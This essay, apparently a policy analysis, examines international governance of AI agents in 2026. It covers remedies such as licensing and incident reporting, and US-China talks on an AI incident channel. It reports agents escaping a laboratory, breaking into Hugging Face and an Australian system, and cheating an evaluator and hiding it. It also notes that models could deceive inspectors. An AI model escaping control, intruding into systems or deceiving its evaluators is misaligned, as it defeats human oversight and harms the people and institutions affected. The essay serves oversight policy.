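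States have some duties to each other even without the Council. A post on Just Security, a website about law and national security, argues for governing AI agents through existing international law, since the harm they do can easily cross borders. An established rule from the Corfu Channel case of 1949 seems relevant. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Australia would struggle to show that Washington knew about the agent in June. After the summer's disclosures, American officials can hardly claim that they never considered an escape possible, but that does not prove they knew of one.

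### Comparing the remedies

Governments, scientists and companies have put forward several remedies, and a state could support all of them at once.

| Remedy | Who backs it | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | The United States and Russia as the main approach; most other states as part of one | Each government supervises the developers on its own territory | The rules are voluntary or nobody enforces them; countries without developers have to trust those that have them |
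| A UN-linked institution | Signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call; Guterres | Agreed thresholds of capability, and outside access to models and test results | Washington or Beijing refuses access; a model cheats on the tests |
| Licensing | Bengio | Developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy | Nobody can supply the proof, so licences become a formality or a ban |
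| Incident reporting between governments | All four briefers at the September 2026 meeting; the United States and China for their own channel | A common definition, a duty on companies to report, and secure channels | The warning comes too late, or the company fails to notice or hides the incident |

National regulation can take effect fastest, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, has little of it. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the agents' attacks exposed gaps in the AI laws of US states, whose regulators must rely on consumer protection and lawsuits instead.

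On 29 September, technology executives joined a White House Accord that promises strong internal controls, independent external audits and board supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, considers it real but small progress. Both assessments are plausible, since an outside auditor might notice a badly secured test environment, but a company that ignored the auditor would not break the law.

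Some members of Congress want more. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced that summer, would require companies to report incidents and the risks of models they use only internally, and would let the government order an emergency shutdown. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that one Commerce Department official would be responsible for enforcement, and that the states could not step in if that official did nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a new federal agency, a ban on AI superintelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to The Blaze.

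An international institution could cover countries that have no laboratories to regulate. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though it has not offered to admit inspectors. The institution's thresholds would also depend on reliable tests. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A model that can deceive its own developer's evaluator might also appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Visiting inspectors who know the system less well would probably be easier to deceive.

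Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* proposes that developers satisfy independent experts before training a system and again before deploying it. The first check would come early enough to cover escapes during testing. The Panel he co-chairs made no such proposal.

His plan conflicts with the Panel's own finding that nobody can guarantee an agent's obedience. A regulator that insisted on real proof could not license the most capable agents, which would amount to a moratorium, while one that accepted weaker evidence would officially approve agents that might still escape. Bengio might well prefer the moratorium. He told the Council he was confident that scientists can build AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and he is working on building it.

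Bengio would also make liability insurance compulsory. Insurers would have a financial reason to inspect laboratories, and a developer that nobody would insure could not train its model. But insurers price risks mostly from past losses, and AI agents have caused few so far. In nuclear energy, one of Bengio's models for licensing, many governments require operators to carry insurance but also cap their liability for an accident. Such a cap is a partial liability shield, which Bessent has refused to give AI companies.

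Incident reporting has the widest support, partly because it is the least demanding proposal. Aviation provides a useful precedent. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have usually escaped penalties since the 1970s. That approach conflicts with Bessent's call for legal consequences, because a company that expects prosecution has a reason to report late or understate the incident. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by punishing concealment much more heavily than the accident itself.

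### What could move the parties

An AI accident that did serious harm across a border would probably influence governments most. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, Soviet leaders said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, states adopted a convention that obliges a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports rather than on inspectors. An AI disaster might likewise bring quick agreement on warnings and much slower agreement on prevention. It might also be harder to trace than radiation, and the injured country could mistake it for an attack.

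Less dramatic evidence could settle part of the argument between Bessent and the Panel. If agents escaped from a laboratory that followed every basic security practice, poor management would explain much less of the problem. The Panel's deeper worry about training would be much weaker if laboratories improved their security and several years passed without an escape, even as agents became far more capable. Outsiders would have to check the laboratories' logs to confirm this, because agents that conceal their actions could escape unnoticed.

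Reliable verification would matter most to the United States and China, because neither wants a pause that only it observes. Inspectors might count the advanced chips in large data centres and confirm that nobody was using them for an undeclared training run, without seeing the model. Engineers would have to show that this works even if a developer hides chips or splits the training between several sites. If they succeeded, neither country would need to fear pausing alone, but Kratsios's objection to outside authority would remain.

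## The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China argued over AI in the Security Council, but they have also discussed it directly, with long interruptions, since officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識* (2026). The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The delegations never met again, although Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later.

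Trump and Xi touched only lightly on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and neither government mentioned it in its summary, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But four days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. On the American side, Bessent wanted shared practices to prevent misuse by keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors. By late September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he was also listing uncontrollable agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

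Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. The timing doesn't support this well, since the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier.

### The Washington summit

The first session took place before the leaders met. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, included AI in their talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 23 September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any global scheme of control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the private talks with Trump's public rejection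 of guardrails. But the talks are compatible with that rejection, because they do not give any other country authority over American laboratories.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology as it was, and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He estimated that it led China by a year or more and said he did not want to share the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

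In his remark, Xi did not ask Trump to slow AI development. A government can compete to build better models and still insist that people be able to switch them off, so neither leader had to give anything up at the meeting. But if Bengio is right that scientists can't yet reliably control the most capable systems, a country that wants control may have to develop them more slowly.

### Two accounts of one agreement

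The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own on the 26th. The American text, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence [SI] Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text contained the same promises but used the term "AI" instead of "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

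The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it valued and respected the American wording and that everyone could keep discussing it as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The reply was polite but did not adopt the term. Two months later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) still reported Xi using the term "AI".

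The difference could matter because Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a new definition of SI. If the definition covered only the most advanced models and an older American model disrupted a Chinese port, Beijing would expect a call about an AI incident, but an American official could answer that no "SI incident" had occurred.

Neither government's summary of the AI agreement mentions human control. Both also leave out what counts as an incident, how quickly one side must warn the other, which offices are responsible, and whether companies must supply the information. The governments promised to set up a channel, but not to use it.

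### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China had moved towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings, and whether an arrangement between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington.

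Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the two governments' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

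Those differences were obvious six days later. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, a journalist asked Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to China News Service (2026).

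Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told the APEC summit that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that people had to watch it and be careful.

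Bessent then announced an agreement that appeared in no written statement from the talks. On 20 November he told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general demand for human control but not this agreement.

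If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding goes further than the Biden–Xi sentence, because it covers other major military operations as well as the launch of nuclear weapons. But it is vague about smaller operations. An officer who only sends a drone to search a map square is still involved in the attack, and a single drone strike is hardly a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless armies define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. The understanding does not provide that definition, because it is only spoken and each side can describe it differently.

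The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the session had taken place, published any result, or said that the incident channel was operating. Both had kept open the option of meeting without publicity, so the session may still have taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

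### What the governments would report

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists have suggested quite different reasons for sending an alert.

Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online system in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By Triolo's standard, Washington would have told Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face, a US-based company, but by Chan's it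 probably would not have, because the damage was limited.

Chan's threshold would spare officials many minor reports, but a government that waits for a hospital to shut down learns about a dangerous behaviour only after it has hurt someone. The break-in was valuable as a warning because it revealed such behaviour while doing little damage.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state television, people involved in China's negotiations have proposed shared grades of risk, including which kinds of AI behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The governments would then agree which events to report, how soon and with what information. World Journal, which relayed the proposals, also quoted the account's warning that the two sides cannot coordinate if they define a major risk differently.

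A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a model for a better trigger for warnings. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials knew what sort of event required a call, even if they could argue about a particular case. An AI agreement could require a warning whenever a developer's agent enters a system abroad without permission, or whenever the developer can no longer stop the agent.

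Even if the two governments agree on what should trigger a warning, each can warn only about incidents it knows of. Triolo pointed out that Washington and Beijing would each first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The proposed FRONTIER Act would do this in the United States. Both governments would also need technical staff who could understand a report and decide within hours whether to pass it on.

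A useful warning may also contain secrets. To help Chinese engineers stop an escaped American agent, Washington might have to describe the agent's abilities and the security flaw it was using. China could use that description to learn about the model, or exploit the flaw against somebody else before it was fixed. Trump's refusal to open American technology to China makes this problem worse. Triolo thought the channel's survival during a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

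A government could also lie about an incident. Suppose American officials discover an AI agent inside an electricity company's computers, and the Chinese government calls to say that it escaped from a Chinese laboratory. That may be true, or Chinese intelligence may have sent the agent. Christopher LaRoche similarly wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is difficult to prove an intrusion was not a deliberate attack, The Straits Times reported. The call would be some evidence of an accident, but the agent's logs would be much better evidence of what happened, especially if the laboratory had saved them before anyone knew about the intrusion.

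A channel does not guarantee that somebody will answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. According to China's foreign ministry, the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The memorandum may help if officers treat an AI incident as an attack.

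### A narrow channel compared with a UN debate

The main reasons for direct talks are practical. The United States and China are the governments most likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, and they can agree on how to contact each other without waiting for the rest of the UN. Two days after the Security Council heard from four experts without adopting anything, the two leaders had at least agreed to set up a channel.

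Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still expected dialogue to help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the realistic choice for the United States and China is between a narrow channel and no arrangement at all.

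On a critical reading, the channel lets both governments look responsible while giving up little, because a warning after an AI escape doesn't require either country to make escapes less likely. Trump can point to safeguards while promising not to slow AI development, and Xi can call for human control without letting inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade scholar, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

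So far the record supports critics of the talks more than defenders. The talks have produced no published definition of an incident and no confirmed channel, and have done little to reduce the danger. But the UN debate can't replace them, because officials couldn't use it to tell an air-defence officer in time that an intrusion was accidental. The two governments could strengthen the defenders' case by publishing a definition and testing the channel, neither of which would reveal much about their AI models.

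Prevention would require more of the two governments. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin (2026) that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could lead to such a discussion. It would be harder for both governments to apply the same test and delay the release of any model that failed it.

Other governments have said little in public about the channel between the United States and China, so their own plans are a better guide to what they want. The six states that signed the Paris Call also want early warnings, and Carney's proposed board would give Canada and France seats alongside the United States and China. Russia joined the two countries in a declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, but it is not part of their AI dialogue.

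Countries outside the September agreement might not be warned of incidents that affect them. If an OpenAI agent again entered an Australian government system, the agreement would not require the United States to tell Australia. China might not be told either, because the channel concerns the two powers and the incident would affect a third country. The United States and China could adopt the duty to notify in the convention that followed Chernobyl, so that a warning goes to the country whose computers the agent has entered as well as to the other power.
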